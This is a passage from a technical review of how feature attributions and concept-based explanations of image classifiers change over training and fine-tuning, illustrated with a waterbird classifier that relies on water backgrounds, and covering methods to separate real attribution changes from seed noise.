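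Consider a network that divides a photograph of a duck on a lake into three patches: the bill, the waterline where the duck's body meets the lake, and the open water. Each patch has an activation of 1. A shape unit adds up the bill and the waterline, and a water unit adds up the waterline and the open water, so both have an activation of 2. The output is

logit for "waterbird" = v_shape · 2 + v_water · 2

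At the first checkpoint both weights are 1. Further training raises v_shape to 3 and v_water to 1.5 and changes nothing else.

At the first checkpoint, the logit is 4 and each hidden unit receives a relevance of 2. The water unit passes 1 to the waterline and 1 to the open water, because each supplied half of its input. The waterline also receives 1 from the shape unit, for a total of 2. Concept relevance propagation for the water unit leaves out the shape unit's contribution.

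| | First checkpoint | Second checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 4 | 9 |
| Relevance of the shape unit | 2 | 6 |
| Relevance of the water unit | 2 | 3 |
| Water unit's share of the total | 50% | 33% |
| Relevance of the bill patch | 1 | 3 |
| Relevance of the waterline patch | 2 | 4.5 |
| Part of this that comes through the water unit | 1 | 1.5 |
| Relevance of the open-water patch | 1 | 1.5 |

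The raw relevance of water rose by 50%, but its share fell from a half to a third. An analyst with only the pixel heatmaps would see relevance at the waterline rise from 2 to 4.5 and might conclude that the network had come to rely much more on water, although most of the increase came through the shape unit.

We can test which number better reflects the network's reliance on water by switching off the water unit. The waterbird logit then drops by 2 at the first checkpoint and by 3 at the second, in line with the raw relevance. But if the landbird logit is zero, the probability of "waterbird" drops from 98.2% to 88.1% at the first checkpoint and only from 99.99% to 99.75% at the second. Measured by probability, the prediction depends on water much less than before, because the shape alone is now nearly enough to produce it.

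### Raw scores, shares and ranks

Logits tend to grow during training, because a network that already classifies its training images correctly can still lower its loss by widening the gaps between its logits. If training tripled all the output weights in the example and did nothing else, the raw relevance of every feature would triple, but the predicted labels and the shares would stay the same. A change in a feature's raw relevance therefore doesn't by itself show that the balance between shape and water has changed.

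Total relevance also changes when training adds the same function to every logit. An analyst can remove this shared function by starting the propagation from the difference between two logits, such as waterbird minus landbird.

*Reasoning Stabilization Point* (2026) uses shares to compare attributions across epochs of fine-tuning, although for text classifiers. It keeps the same set of examples throughout and computes

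share of feature j = |R_j| / Σ_k |R_k|

The formula uses absolute values because positive and negative scores can cancel. For example, relevances of +10 and −9 give a logit of 1, so dividing by the logit would produce shares of 1,000% and −900%, while the formula gives 53% and 47%. But a feature that switched from supporting a class to opposing it could keep the same share, so the analyst should also report the sign.

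Raw scores are suited to measuring how much a feature adds to a particular logit, for instance to check the attribution against the drop in the logit when the feature is removed. Shares are better for checking whether the balance between features has shifted, though a share can fall simply because other features have grown. Ranks are useful when the scales aren't comparable, as with two layers or two attribution methods, or when the analyst only wants to choose which features to inspect. They are too crude for measuring change. If two features go from shares of 51% and 49% to 49% and 51%, their ranks swap although the shares barely changed, and if they go to 99% and 1% instead, their ranks stay the same despite the large change. Since shares and ranks can be computed from the raw scores, it makes sense to publish the raw scores and the logit.

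### Attribution size and spread over training

In an early attempt to follow attributions through training, Terzieva, Muschalik and colleagues (2023, *Identifying Trends in Feature Attributions During Training of Neural Networks*) trained several networks on FashionMNIST (small grey pictures of clothes) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object). During training, they made heatmaps for training images and for images the networks had not trained on. They summarised the heatmaps by the overall size of the scores and by their entropy, which measures how evenly the scores are spread.

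They used LRP and Grad-CAM. The latter works at one convolutional layer, usually the last. For each channel k it averages the gradient of the class score over all positions to get a weight α_k, then adds up the channels' activation maps A_k and discards negative values:

heatmap = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A_k)

The map has the low resolution of the layer, and its sum need not equal the logit.

Overall, the scores grew during training and their entropy fell, regardless of how well the network generalised. We should expect LRP scores to grow even if the network keeps using the same features in the same proportions. The positive relevance has to add up to at least the logit, so it must eventually grow if the logit keeps growing. Growth in LRP scores is therefore weak evidence that any particular feature became more important.

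Grad-CAM was even less useful. Terzieva and colleagues describe its values in their slides as "very volatile" and report no significant results for it. The slides also show that the correlations they computed differed depending on whether the network was overfitting, so generalisation may have had some influence after all. The study was small, and its summary measures don't capture what the highlighted pixels depict.

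### Sensitivity to a concept's direction

The alternative to propagation is to ask how the class score would respond if the activations moved slightly in the direction of a concept. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, call their version Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV. The analyst collects images of the concept, such as water, and random other images, and fits a linear probe to tell them apart at one layer. The concept activation vector v is the unit vector perpendicular to the probe's boundary, pointing towards the concept. The sensitivity of a class to the concept for image x is

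S(x) = (gradient of the class logit with respect to the layer's activations) · v

and the TCAV score is the fraction of the class's images for which S(x) is positive.

The analyst can refit the concept vector at each checkpoint with the same images, which avoids most of the matching problem. Kim and colleagues got results from concepts defined by as few as 30 images from a search engine. They found, for example, that red was important for "fire engine" and stripes for "zebra" in two widely used networks.

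However, the TCAV score has a serious weakness for tracking change because it counts only the signs of S(x). In the small network, the vector for water points along the water unit, so S(x) equals v_water for every image. This value is 1 at the first checkpoint and 1.5 at the second, so the TCAV score is 1 both times. It would still be 1 if v_water fell to 0.01. *E-TCAV* (2026) shows that TCAV scores are always 0 or 1 at the layer just before the output if the output layer is affine (a weighted sum plus a constant), as it is in most classifiers. The gradient there is the same for all images, so S(x) always has the same sign. At earlier layers the gradient varies between images, but the score still doesn't reflect the size of S(x). Kim and colleagues note that one could use this size instead. Averaging S(x) over the class would show the change from 1 to 1.5, but the analyst would again have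 to allow for growing logits.

The concept vector also varies with the random images used to compute it, so Kim and colleagues typically repeat the procedure 500 times and accept a concept only if the mean score differs significantly from 0.5. This tests whether the concept matters at one checkpoint, but it doesn't test whether the concept matters more there than at another. According to *α-TCAV* (2026), counting signs with a single vector can give the score a large variance, which may not vanish with more data. The score averaged over several vectors, which *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) defines as the multi-run score, varies less but takes more computation.

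A biased choice of images does more harm than a noisy one. If all the water photographs contain waterbirds and all the others contain landbirds, the vector will point halfway between the directions for shape and water. The measured sensitivity to "water" rises from (1 + 1)/√2 = 1.4 to (3 + 1.5)/√2 = 3.2, mostly because of the bird's shape. Delzer and Bender avoid this by computing the vector from images of a single class, with and without the spurious feature. They also prefer to compute it from the covariance between the activations and the concept labels rather than from the weights of a linear classifier, which earlier work found to be sensitive to noise.

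### Scoring a unit's change of concept

*Concept Evolution in Deep Learning Training* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2023) adapted TCAV to training. Its system, ConceptEvo, builds a shared space for units from different checkpoints. It starts with a fully trained network and finds the ten images that activate each unit most. It then positions the units so that those with the same top images lie close together, and positions the images so that each unit lies near the average of its top images. ConceptEvo can then place a unit from any other checkpoint, or from another network, at the average position of that unit's own top images.

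To check the space, Park and colleagues showed 260 people sets of six units, with five neighbours in the space and one random unit. People could tell which units belonged together. The area under the curve (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) was 0.90 for units from one network and 0.86 for units from different networks and epochs.

The second part of the system scores whether a unit's change between epochs t and t′ helps a class. Instead of a concept vector, it uses the unit's own change in activation:

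S(x) = (gradient of the class logit at epoch t) · (unit's activations at t′ − unit's activations at t)

The importance of the change is the fraction of the class's images for which S(x) is positive. In VGG16, an older convolutional network, one unit went from detecting orange circles to detecting hands. This change had an importance of 0.92 for the class "bow tie", meaning that it raised the class score for 92% of bow tie images. Other units that came to detect necks and faces were also important for the class. Park and colleagues looked through the images and found that over 70% of them show a person wearing the bow tie. The network acquired these spurious features because they help, and importance alone would not distinguish them from a detector of the bow tie's knot.

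Park and colleagues also tested directly how much the network relied on these changes, which most studies of attributions during training do not do. For 100 random ImageNet classes, they ranked the units in each layer by the importance of their change, divided them into quarters, and put the old activations of one quarter back into the newer network. Accuracy fell most when they reverted the most important quarter, and sometimes rose when they reverted the least important. The results held in VGG16, InceptionV3 and ConvNeXt, a more modern network. The score therefore identifies changes that matter to accuracy, at least for groups of units. Reverting units one by one would have taken too much computation, so they did not test the hand detector's score of 0.92 individually.

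The score also misses changes in how later layers use a unit, because ConceptEvo captures only changes in what the unit detects. This kind of change happens when developers refit only the last layer. In our small network, the activations of the shape and water units are the same at both checkpoints, so S(x) is zero for both and neither change counts as important, even though the relevance of shape tripled.

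Using the shared space, Park and colleagues did find one danger of continued training. When they trained VGG16 with a learning rate of 0.05 instead of 0.01, its units lost most of their variety, and almost all the units in the last convolutional layer came to respond mainly to backgrounds. Training for another 40 epochs did not restore the variety.

### Dependence on named features

Penzel, Reimers and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Neural Network Training on a Feature Level using Conditional Independence*, used a different approach that needs no access to the network's activations or gradients. They measured features such as the colour of a skin lesion directly from the images or their records, and tested whether the network's predictions depended on these features given the true label. They conditioned on the label because the predictions of any good classifier correlate with everything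 that correlates with the label. For the bird classifier, this means testing whether the prediction varies with the background among waterbirds alone, and separately among landbirds.

No test of this kind is reliable for all continuous data, so they ran three and used the majority result, with a significance threshold of 0.01. They repeated this throughout training for three tasks.

In the first experiment, each input consisted of 100 numbers, of which only the first and last mattered. A small network initially used 26% of the numbers. After some epochs it used three, matched a linear classifier's accuracy of 86.9%, and stayed at that accuracy for about 20 epochs. Its accuracy then improved again, and from epoch 45 it used only the two numbers that mattered.

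The second task was to tell handwritten threes from eights. The 20 features were an image's distances to the average images of the ten digits and of ten kinds of clothing. The network used most of them in the first few epochs and had stopped using more than half by the end. After epoch 70 its accuracy hardly improved, but the set of features it used kept changing. According to one of the three tests, the network used nearly all the features throughout training, which Penzel and colleagues regard as a failure of the test.

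In the third and most realistic task, networks had to tell melanomas from harmless moles in over 33,000 photographs. Penzel and colleagues compared a network pretrained on ImageNet with one trained from scratch, measuring whether each used 12 features. At the start, the pretrained network used a quarter of the features and the other used none, but after about 200 batches of images both used around 60%. By the end, both depended on lesion colour and on four features that the researchers considered biases: the patient's age, sex and skin colour, and coloured patches in the photograph. Among the medical features, the pretrained network depended more on an irregular border, while the network trained from scratch depended more on small structures within the lesion that dermatologists look for. A second run from scratch gave very similar results. Two networks can therefore use the same number of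 features but different ones, which an analyst can see only by listing the features by name.

However, a network's predictions can depend statistically on a feature that the network doesn't use. For example, both networks seemed to use the image's identification number in the archive, which they could not see. The numbers are consecutive, so they indicate which collection a photograph came from, and the collections probably differ in visible ways. As Penzel and colleagues say, the method can't establish that changing a feature would change the prediction. It also gives only a yes or no for each feature, so it can't detect when a network relies on a feature half as much as before.

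### Newer studies of image classifiers

Of the more recent papers, *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) comes closest to tracking relevance itself. It studies networks trained on deliberately altered images to make them harder to fool. At successive epochs, it correlates the feature attributions of each class with those of every other class. The correlation is high if two classes use the same features, as "automobile" and "truck" might both use wheels. Among the epochs shown, this overlap was greatest at epoch 110, then gradually declined as the network began to overfit. Correlations don't depend on overall scale, so growing logits alone can't explain the pattern. The pattern may not occur in ordinary training.

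Like the maps by Järve and colleagues, other successors track what networks encode, not what their predictions rely on. *FastCAV* (2025) computes concept activation vectors fast enough to repeat the computation throughout the training of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The accuracy of the linear classifiers that define the vectors rose during training, and it rose sharply after each tenfold reduction in the learning rate. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) compares concepts in vision transformers before and after fine-tuning.

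## Telling a real change in an attribution from noise

Heatmaps differ even between networks trained identically except for the random seed, and some attribution methods give a different heatmap each time they run on the same network and image. To recognise a real change after an update, the analyst has to know how much heatmaps vary by chance.

### Variation between training runs

The random seed determines the random parts of training, such as the starting weights, the order of the images and any random cropping. Runs with different seeds usually reach similar accuracy, but even the sign of an attribution can differ between separately trained models. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) compared the gradients of several models on the German Credit dataset, a table of loan applicants. Some features counted towards a prediction in one model and against the same prediction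 in another. An ensemble of 15 models gave more consistent attributions, but this doesn't help explain a single network already in use.

Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, measured such variation for image classifiers. They divided the training images into five equal parts, or folds, and trained five networks, each on four of the folds. For each image, they compared the heatmap from the network that had not trained on it with the heatmaps from the others, using the distance

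δ = 1 − |ρ|

where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation between the pixel scores. Pairs in which both networks classified the image correctly count towards a score called mean generalizability:

MeGe = 1 / (1 + mean δ)

A second score, relative consistency, also uses the pairs in which only one network was right. It is 1 if a threshold on δ separates these pairs perfectly from the others, and 0 if no threshold helps. The idea is that a heatmap that looks the same for a right and a wrong answer explains neither. On CIFAR10, relative consistency was 0.64 for Grad-CAM and 0.11 for integrated gradients. Both scores fell when Fel and colleagues damaged the networks by adding noise to their weights or training them on wrong labels.

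An analyst who uses this measure to follow an update should drop the absolute value, which makes a completely reversed ranking count as identical. Fel and colleagues also warn that multiplying by the pixel values, as integrated gradients does, makes a method look more stable than it is because both heatmaps contain the same image. Networks from different folds were trained on different data, so they are a suitable comparison when the developers replaced part of the training set. If the data stayed the same, runs that differ only in their seed are a fairer comparison.

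### Variation within the attribution method

Some of the variation comes from the attribution method rather than from training. LIME, for example, hides random parts of an image and fits a simple model to the classifier's resulting scores. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) ran LIME on one photograph and one ResNet-50, and changing only LIME's random seed changed the heatmap. The analyst can control for this by fixing all other settings and running the method several times on the same checkpoint. *Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022) offers a more formal version, with a significance test and a confidence interval for each attribution score.

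Smoothing the heatmaps also reduces the randomness, but it can hide real differences. Bansal and colleagues compared gradient heatmaps from an ordinary ResNet-50 and a version trained to withstand small changes to its input. The average similarity was 0.239, where 1 means identical. When they made the ordinary network's heatmaps with guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals, the similarity rose to 0.377, although neither network had changed.

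Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, kept the networks fixed and altered the images. They rotated each image by 15 degrees, shifted it by 20 pixels, brightened it, added noise or compressed it. They compared the heatmaps before and after only if the predicted class had stayed the same, since a new prediction may deserve a new explanation. The comparison used the similarity of local patterns, the rank correlation and the overlap between the 100 highest scores. On ImageNet the averages were:

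| Method | Local patterns | Rank correlation (rescaled) | Overlap of top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.314 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.060 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.037 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.072 |

The rescaled correlation is 0.5 when two rankings are unrelated, so the 0.603 for integrated gradients corresponds to an ordinary correlation of only 0.21. Grad-CAM was the most stable method for all four architectures and three datasets, and the choice of method mattered more than the architecture. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar stress that a stable method can still be wrong. They suggest that Grad-CAM's coarse maps, which are 7 by 7 values for some networks, smooth out small disturbances, and the same coarseness could hide a small change in the model.

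The individual figures call for some caution. The supplement to *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* reports that fewer than 0.1% of ImageNet images kept their predicted class after the shift, the brightening or the compression. Moderate compression rarely changes an ImageNet classifier's prediction, so a fault in the image processing seems likely. The rotation test apparently compared the heatmaps without rotating them back, so a heatmap that followed the object perfectly would count as unstable. Added noise is therefore the cleanest test. Under noise, a ResNet-50 had a combined score of 0.877 with Grad-CAM and 0.642 with integrated gradients.

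Attributions from before and after an update are best compared by giving both checkpoints identical image files, keeping only the images whose predicted class stayed the same, and choosing the similarity measure in advance. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), a study of a widely used attribution method, found that measures based on the size of the scores can make attributions look stable when they are substantially unstable, so a rank-based measure is worth reporting as well.

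### One update seen through two methods

The choice of attribution method can also affect conclusions about fine-tuning. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) argues that a claim about stable explanations is invalid unless it names the attribution method or holds across several. Elangovan and Ting trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes, training only the last layer for ten epochs and then all the layers for ten more. They compared heatmaps from epochs 8 and 19 for the 2,430 test images that all three networks had classified correctly at both epochs.

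They made the heatmaps with two relatives of Grad-CAM. LayerCAM weights each position in a channel by its own gradient, while Grad-CAM++ uses higher-order gradients. The score was the overlap between the highlighted regions before and after fine-tuning, divided by their combined area:

| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
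| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 appears to be the most stable network when measured with LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 does when measured with Grad-CAM++. This reversal is the paper's main result, but it depends heavily on how the classes are weighted. Elangovan and Ting gave rarer classes more weight, and tuberculosis, with 141 of the 3,354 test images, received 53% of the total. It contributes 0.528 × (0.775 − 0.617) = 0.083 to InceptionV3's lead with LayerCAM, which is more than the whole lead of 0.078. Without the weights, the lead shrinks to 0.019, which they class as negligible. Pneumonia is the only class for which the more stable of these two networks depends on the method.

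The results support the broader claim that the amount of change depends on the attribution method. For COVID-19 images, InceptionV3's overlap between the same two checkpoints was 0.720 with LayerCAM and 0.404 with Grad-CAM++. The results can't show whether either number is unusual, because Elangovan and Ting report no repeated runs with different seeds. An overlap of 0.7 might reflect a large change or be about what a second run would produce. They also did not edit the X-rays to test whether the networks had come to rely on different regions.

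### Comparing an update with a noise floor

A better test for the bird classifier combines these controls:

1. Choose a fixed set of photographs that both the old and the updated checkpoint classify correctly. Use the same preprocessing, the same target class and the same attribution settings throughout.
2. Train several copies of the old classifier that differ only in their seed. Measure the distance between the heatmaps of each pair of copies. The range of these distances is the noise floor.
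3. Measure the distance between the old and the updated checkpoint, and check whether it lies above the floor.
4. Repeat the comparison with a second attribution method of a different kind. If the first propagates relevance backwards, the second could cover patches of the image and record how the probability changes.
5. Edit the feature in the photographs and compare the effect on the output at both checkpoints.

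Heatmaps are convenient for comparing models trained with different seeds because their pixels correspond even though the models' units don't. But the analyst can't tell from the distance between two heatmaps which feature changed, and so still needs the edit in the last step.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. The analyst trains five copies, which form ten pairs, and measures distance as 1 − ρ, averaged over photographs of waterbirds on water. The last column gives the average drop in the probability of "waterbird" when land replaces the water.

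| | Distance, relevance | Distance, covered patches | Drop after edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five copies with different seeds | 0.18 to 0.27 | 0.22 to 0.31 | 0.31 to 0.40 |
| Old checkpoint | | | 0.36 |
| Update A | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| Update B | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Update C | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

For update A, the developers fine-tuned the network on photographs in which many waterbirds stand on land. Both distances are well above the floor, and the edit now has much less effect than in any of the five copies. The analyst can conclude that the network relies less on water.

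Update B used photographs from a new camera. There is no evidence that it caused a larger change than a different seed would have produced. Neither distance is above the floor, and the effect of the edit has hardly changed. The heatmaps still differ from the old ones, and anyone who looked through a few of them could probably find a duck with dimmer water around it.

Update C came with a new way of coding the pixel values. The relevance heatmaps changed a lot, but the second method and the edit showed nothing unusual. The new coding probably changed the heatmaps, as recoding did for the two-feature classifier.

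The result for update B doesn't rule out a small real change. An updated network inherits the old network's weights, whereas the five copies started from different ones, so the floor is rather high for continued training and a small change could fall below it. For a more sensitive test, the analyst can continue training from the old checkpoint on the old data, for as many steps as the update took, and repeat this several times with different seeds. The distance from the old checkpoint to each of these control runs shows how much further training changes without the new photographs.

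Suppose five control runs end up at distances of 0.15 to 0.20 from the old checkpoint, and update B ends up at 0.21. If the new photographs made no difference, the update would be just another such run, with a one in six chance of being the furthest. To reduce this chance to one in twenty, the analyst needs 19 control runs. Similarly, the ten pairs of copies in the first test shouldn't be counted as ten observations, because they reuse the same five networks. A team that can do only a few runs should report where the update ranks and not call it significant.

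The edit also needs a control, because pasting in a new background can leave visible seams. The analyst can replace the water with different water in a second edit. Any drop in probability from that edit is due to the pasting.

### Using regions instead of pixels

Comparing attributions over larger regions can reduce noise. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents OSCAR, which averages attributions over blocks of the image, ranks the blocks within each image and takes each block's median rank over the test set. Averaging removes some pixel noise, and ranking removes differences in scale.

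OSCAR compares the rankings from three networks. In the CelebA experiment, the network under test learned to recognise blond hair from 10,000 portraits that included only 25 blond men and 25 women who were not blond. A reference network learned the same task from more balanced data, and a third network learned to predict gender. Achara and colleagues used the reference network's ranks to predict those of each of the other two, then correlated what was left over:

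partial correlation = correlation(e_test, e_gender)

Here e_test and e_gender are the parts of the test and gender rankings that the reference ranking does not explain. A high value means the test network emphasises the same regions as the gender network, beyond what the hair task explains.

For a ResNet-50, the partial correlation was about 0.96. It fell as Achara and colleagues added more exceptions to the training set, and became negative before the two groups were fully balanced. When they trained all three networks again with other seeds, the correlations on CelebA remained very similar. The same experiments distinguish relying on a feature from encoding it. A probe recovered gender almost as well from the balanced network as from the most biased one (AUC 0.972 and 0.982), although the balanced network had much better worst-group accuracy.

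To audit an update, an analyst could compute the partial correlation for both checkpoints with the same two comparison networks. This requires images in which corresponding parts lie in roughly the same place, such as cropped faces or X-rays, but not photographs of birds in varying positions. The analyst should judge the difference against the spread between seeds rather than with OSCAR's permutation test. That test shuffles the blocks as if they were independent, but neighbouring blocks are bound to have similar scores because OSCAR's coarser grid spreads the 49 values of a ResNet-50's Grad-CAM map over 196 blocks.

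### Errors that every run repeats

More seeds don't help against an error that all the runs share. *Probing the Probes* demonstrates such an error in concept vectors. For each of 148 concepts, such as "horse", it fitted a linear probe to the activations of a ResNet-50. It then trained a second probe to detect the concept, using as positive examples images that the first probe had wrongly flagged. Although the second probes were trained without any real examples of their concepts, they detected them with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing.

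The two vectors for a concept also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet". Some of the 0.62 comes from the experiment's design, because the first probe selected the images that trained the second.

Suppose a "horse" vector largely tracks fields. If fine-tuning changed how the network uses fields, the measured relevance of "horse" would change too. That change could be well above the noise floor and appear with every seed, because it would be a real change, wrongly attributed to horses. To catch this error, the analyst has to edit the horse and the field separately, or fit the vector to images in which fields are equally common with and without horses.

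### Whether variation between seeds is noise

One might object to using the spread between seeds as a noise floor. A network trained from another seed is a different classifier that may be equally good, and its attributions may describe it correctly. The spread would then be information about the different ways to solve the task. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* similarly describes explanations that differ substantially but are each valid, and it separates differences due to training and model selection from those due to randomness in the explanation method.

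Networks trained from different seeds may differ less in what they encode than in their attributions. In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) trained several ResNet-18 networks on a tenth of ImageNet and fitted probes for two concepts, snakes and sharp transitions between finely detailed and smooth areas. Probes for the same concept and layer reached similar accuracy in different networks. They then estimated which training images had contributed most to each concept and retrained the networks without the top 10,000 (about 8% of the training set). The probes' accuracy did not change, and they conclude that the concept stayed in the same place in the network.

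This evidence is limited. After removing the images, they tested only the layer where both concepts had been clearest, and the test set for the second concept contained just 20 images. Still, the result is consistent with the idea that many training images support each concept and that different runs encode much the same things. It leaves open how much each run relies on what it encodes.

The objection is right that different seeds produce real differences between networks, such as how much they rely on water, whereas two LIME heatmaps of the same network differ only because of noise. Whether to treat the differences between seeds as noise depends on what the analyst wants to know. To find out what the deployed network relies on now, the analyst can edit the photographs and compare the old and new checkpoints directly. A repeatable drop in reliance is real for that network even if it is smaller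 than the spread between seeds. The analyst needs the floor to credit the change to the new data, or to predict that the same update would have the same effect on another run.

The analyst should also publish each seed's result, not only the average or range. Suppose replacing the water lowers the probability of "waterbird" by 0.05 in two networks and by 0.60 in the other three. Whether a network trained on this data relies on water is then largely a matter of chance, and an accuracy check on ordinary photographs might not distinguish the two kinds of network.

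## Predicting whether a spurious feature survives more training on the same data

Suppose the bird classifier relies heavily on water at one checkpoint and, after more epochs on the same photographs, becomes much better at recognising the birds' shape. Experiments and theory on small networks suggest that it usually keeps relying on the water, even though shape is the more reliable cue, and that how much it does so depends mainly on how strongly water and label are correlated in the training data.

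### Why easy features come first

Networks trained by gradient descent tend to learn simple features before complex ones, or instead of them, a tendency called simplicity bias. Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, demonstrates it with images that join a handwritten digit to a photograph. The label is the class of the photograph, but during training one digit always appears with automobiles and cats, and another always with trucks and dogs. Du then tested the network on every combination of digit and photograph. When an image contained the first digit, the network answered "automobile" or "cat" 99.7% of the time, and it classified 99% of the dogs as cats. It apparently used the digit to narrow the choice to two classes, and the photograph only to choose between them. Because every training image followed the same pairing, the network could fit the training data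 without learning to distinguish cats from dogs.

In most real datasets some images do break the rule. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, prove which feature then gets ahead at the start of training. Let λ be the share of training images in which the background matches the bird, and let β_core and β_spur be the strengths of the two features, meaning how readily the network's output responds to training on each. A feature's margin is the amount it adds to the score of the class it indicates. The margins start to grow at the rates

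core: β_core / 2

spurious: β_spur (2λ − 1) / 2

The factor 2λ − 1 appears because each exception, such as a waterbird on land, cancels the effect of one matching image. The spurious margin therefore grows faster than the core margin exactly when β_spur (2λ − 1) > β_core. If 95% of backgrounds match, the background's margin grows faster unless the bird's shape is at least 90% as strong a feature. If only 60% match, the background's margin grows faster only when the background is more than five times as strong a feature as the shape.

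Fazla and Hashemi also followed a ResNet-50 during training on Waterbirds. They recorded its logits for landbirds on land, using the whole image, the bird alone and the background alone. The logits for the background settled much sooner than those for the bird.

The theorem assumes that the network has separate parts for the bird and the background, and is so wide that its response to a change in its weights stays about the same as at the start of training. Nobody knows the two strengths in advance for a real dataset. The theorem also covers only an initial stretch of training, so it can explain why the network learns the water faster than the shape at first, but not what happens to the water once the network has learned the shape.

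### Following both features through training

Qiu and colleagues designed an artificial dataset to answer that question. Each input is a string of +1s and −1s. Some of the entries determine a core feature, others determine a spurious feature, and the rest are noise. In one version, each feature is the product of its entries, so it depends on whether the number of −1s among them is odd or even. Products of more entries are harder to learn. The label always equals the core feature and equals the spurious feature with probability λ. The spurious feature is uncorrelated with the label at λ = 0.5 and always matches it at λ = 1.

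The network had two layers and 100 hidden units. It received new examples throughout training, so it couldn't succeed by memorising them. To find out what it encoded, Qiu and colleagues refitted its last layer on balanced data to predict one of the features, then measured how well the predictions correlated with it. This decoded correlation is a linear probe's score, where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect recovery.

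In the main experiment, the spurious feature had 4 entries, the core feature had 10, and λ was 0.9. The network learned the spurious feature first. Qiu and colleagues calculate that, at the start of training, the gradient favours the 4-entry feature by a factor that grows as the cube of the input length. When the features were "staircase" functions instead, which a network can learn one step at a time, the network learned both features at the same time.

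A strong correlation also made the network learn the core feature later. The delay was small up to about λ = 0.8 and then grew steeply, but the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly even at λ = 0.99.

At high λ, the network kept the spurious feature after learning the core one. The decoded spurious correlation stayed high however long training continued, and penalising large weights made no difference. The network also kept using the feature, with output weights averaging 0.97 for the spurious units and 1.53 for the core units. When λ was around 0.6, the decoded correlation and the spurious units' output weights both declined as the network learned the core feature, so it partly forgot the spurious one.

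The network retains the spurious feature partly because different hidden units learned the two features. Units that learned the spurious feature early kept it, and the core feature emerged in other units. Qiu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a unit that has learned the spurious feature receives no gradient towards the core entries, so the network can learn the core feature without overwriting the spurious one.

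They looked for the same separation in image classifiers by refitting the last layer once for the core feature and once for the spurious one, and counting the units with large weights. On Waterbirds, 135 units had large weights for the bird, 72 for the background and 6 for both. Without the 6 shared units, the decoded correlation fell from 0.834 to 0.779 for the bird and from 0.826 to 0.816 for the background. The counts were similar for CelebA and for a set of images that combine digits with photographs.

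The small overlap is weaker evidence for separate subnetworks than it seems, because groups of 135 and 72 units picked at random from the 2,048 in a ResNet-50's final layer would share only about 5 units on average. It shows that the two features can be recovered from mostly different units, but not that training separated the features.

Pretraining also makes the image results harder to interpret. Networks pretrained on ImageNet relied little on the spurious feature throughout training, and Qiu and colleagues note that such networks often encode the core feature well from the start. A network trained from random weights never learned to recognise the birds in Waterbirds. A pretrained network probably encodes water before it sees any Waterbirds images, so we can't infer which feature it learned first from its ability to detect water afterwards. The artificial data provide the clearest evidence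 on the order of learning.

### How much of the spurious feature should remain

We can calculate how strongly an ideal network would keep using the background. As in the two-feature classifier, suppose the score is the sum of a contribution from the bird's shape and one from the background. Let c be the core margin, the amount by which the shape favours the correct class, and let s be the spurious margin, the amount by which the background favours the class it usually accompanies. The correct class then gets a score of c + s if the background matches and c − s if it doesn't. The average loss, leaving out a constant factor, is

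L = −λ log φ(c + s) − (1 − λ) log φ(c − s)

where φ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the sigmoid function, which turns a score into a probability. To find the best s for a given c, we set the derivative with respect to s to zero:

λ [1 − φ(c + s)] = (1 − λ) [1 − φ(c − s)]

The left side is the upward push on s from matching images, and the right side is the downward push from exceptions. Each image's push is proportional to the probability that the network still gives to the wrong class.

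Before the network has learned anything about shape, c = 0 and the equation reduces to φ(s) = λ, or

s = log(λ / (1 − λ))

This quantity is the log-odds. For λ = 0.9 it is log 9 = 2.20, which makes the network 90% confident in an answer that is right 90% of the time.

Relying on the background also delays learning the core feature, the shape. The network now gives the wrong class a probability of 0.1 on the 90% of images whose background matches the class, and 0.9 on the other 10%. The average is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, compared with 0.5 for an untrained network, so the training signal for the shape is only 36% as strong as it would be without the background. In general the fraction is 4λ(1 − λ), which is about 4% at λ = 0.99.

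Now suppose the network has learned the shape and c is large. For large x, 1 − φ(x) is approximately e^(−x), so the condition becomes

λ e^(−c−s) = (1 − λ) e^(−c+s)

The factor e^(−c) cancels, leaving

s = ½ log(λ / (1 − λ))

The best spurious margin therefore approaches half the log-odds, which is 1.10 for λ = 0.9. A larger c makes both kinds of image easier to the same degree, so it no longer affects the balance between them.

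Under the loss used by Qiu and colleagues, the best s is close to 1.10 for any large finite c. In the limit of infinite c, the loss is zero for every finite s, so s = 0 is no better than any other finite value. Their remark that s tends to 0 as c tends to infinity therefore doesn't follow from their loss. Correcting it strengthens their main conclusion, because even an ideal network with a very confident core feature keeps using the spurious one.

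### Why the attribution share is misleading

For a photograph in which both cues agree, an attribution method that divides the score correctly gives s to the background and c to the bird. The background's share is s/(s + c). With λ = 0.9 and the best s for each c, the values are:

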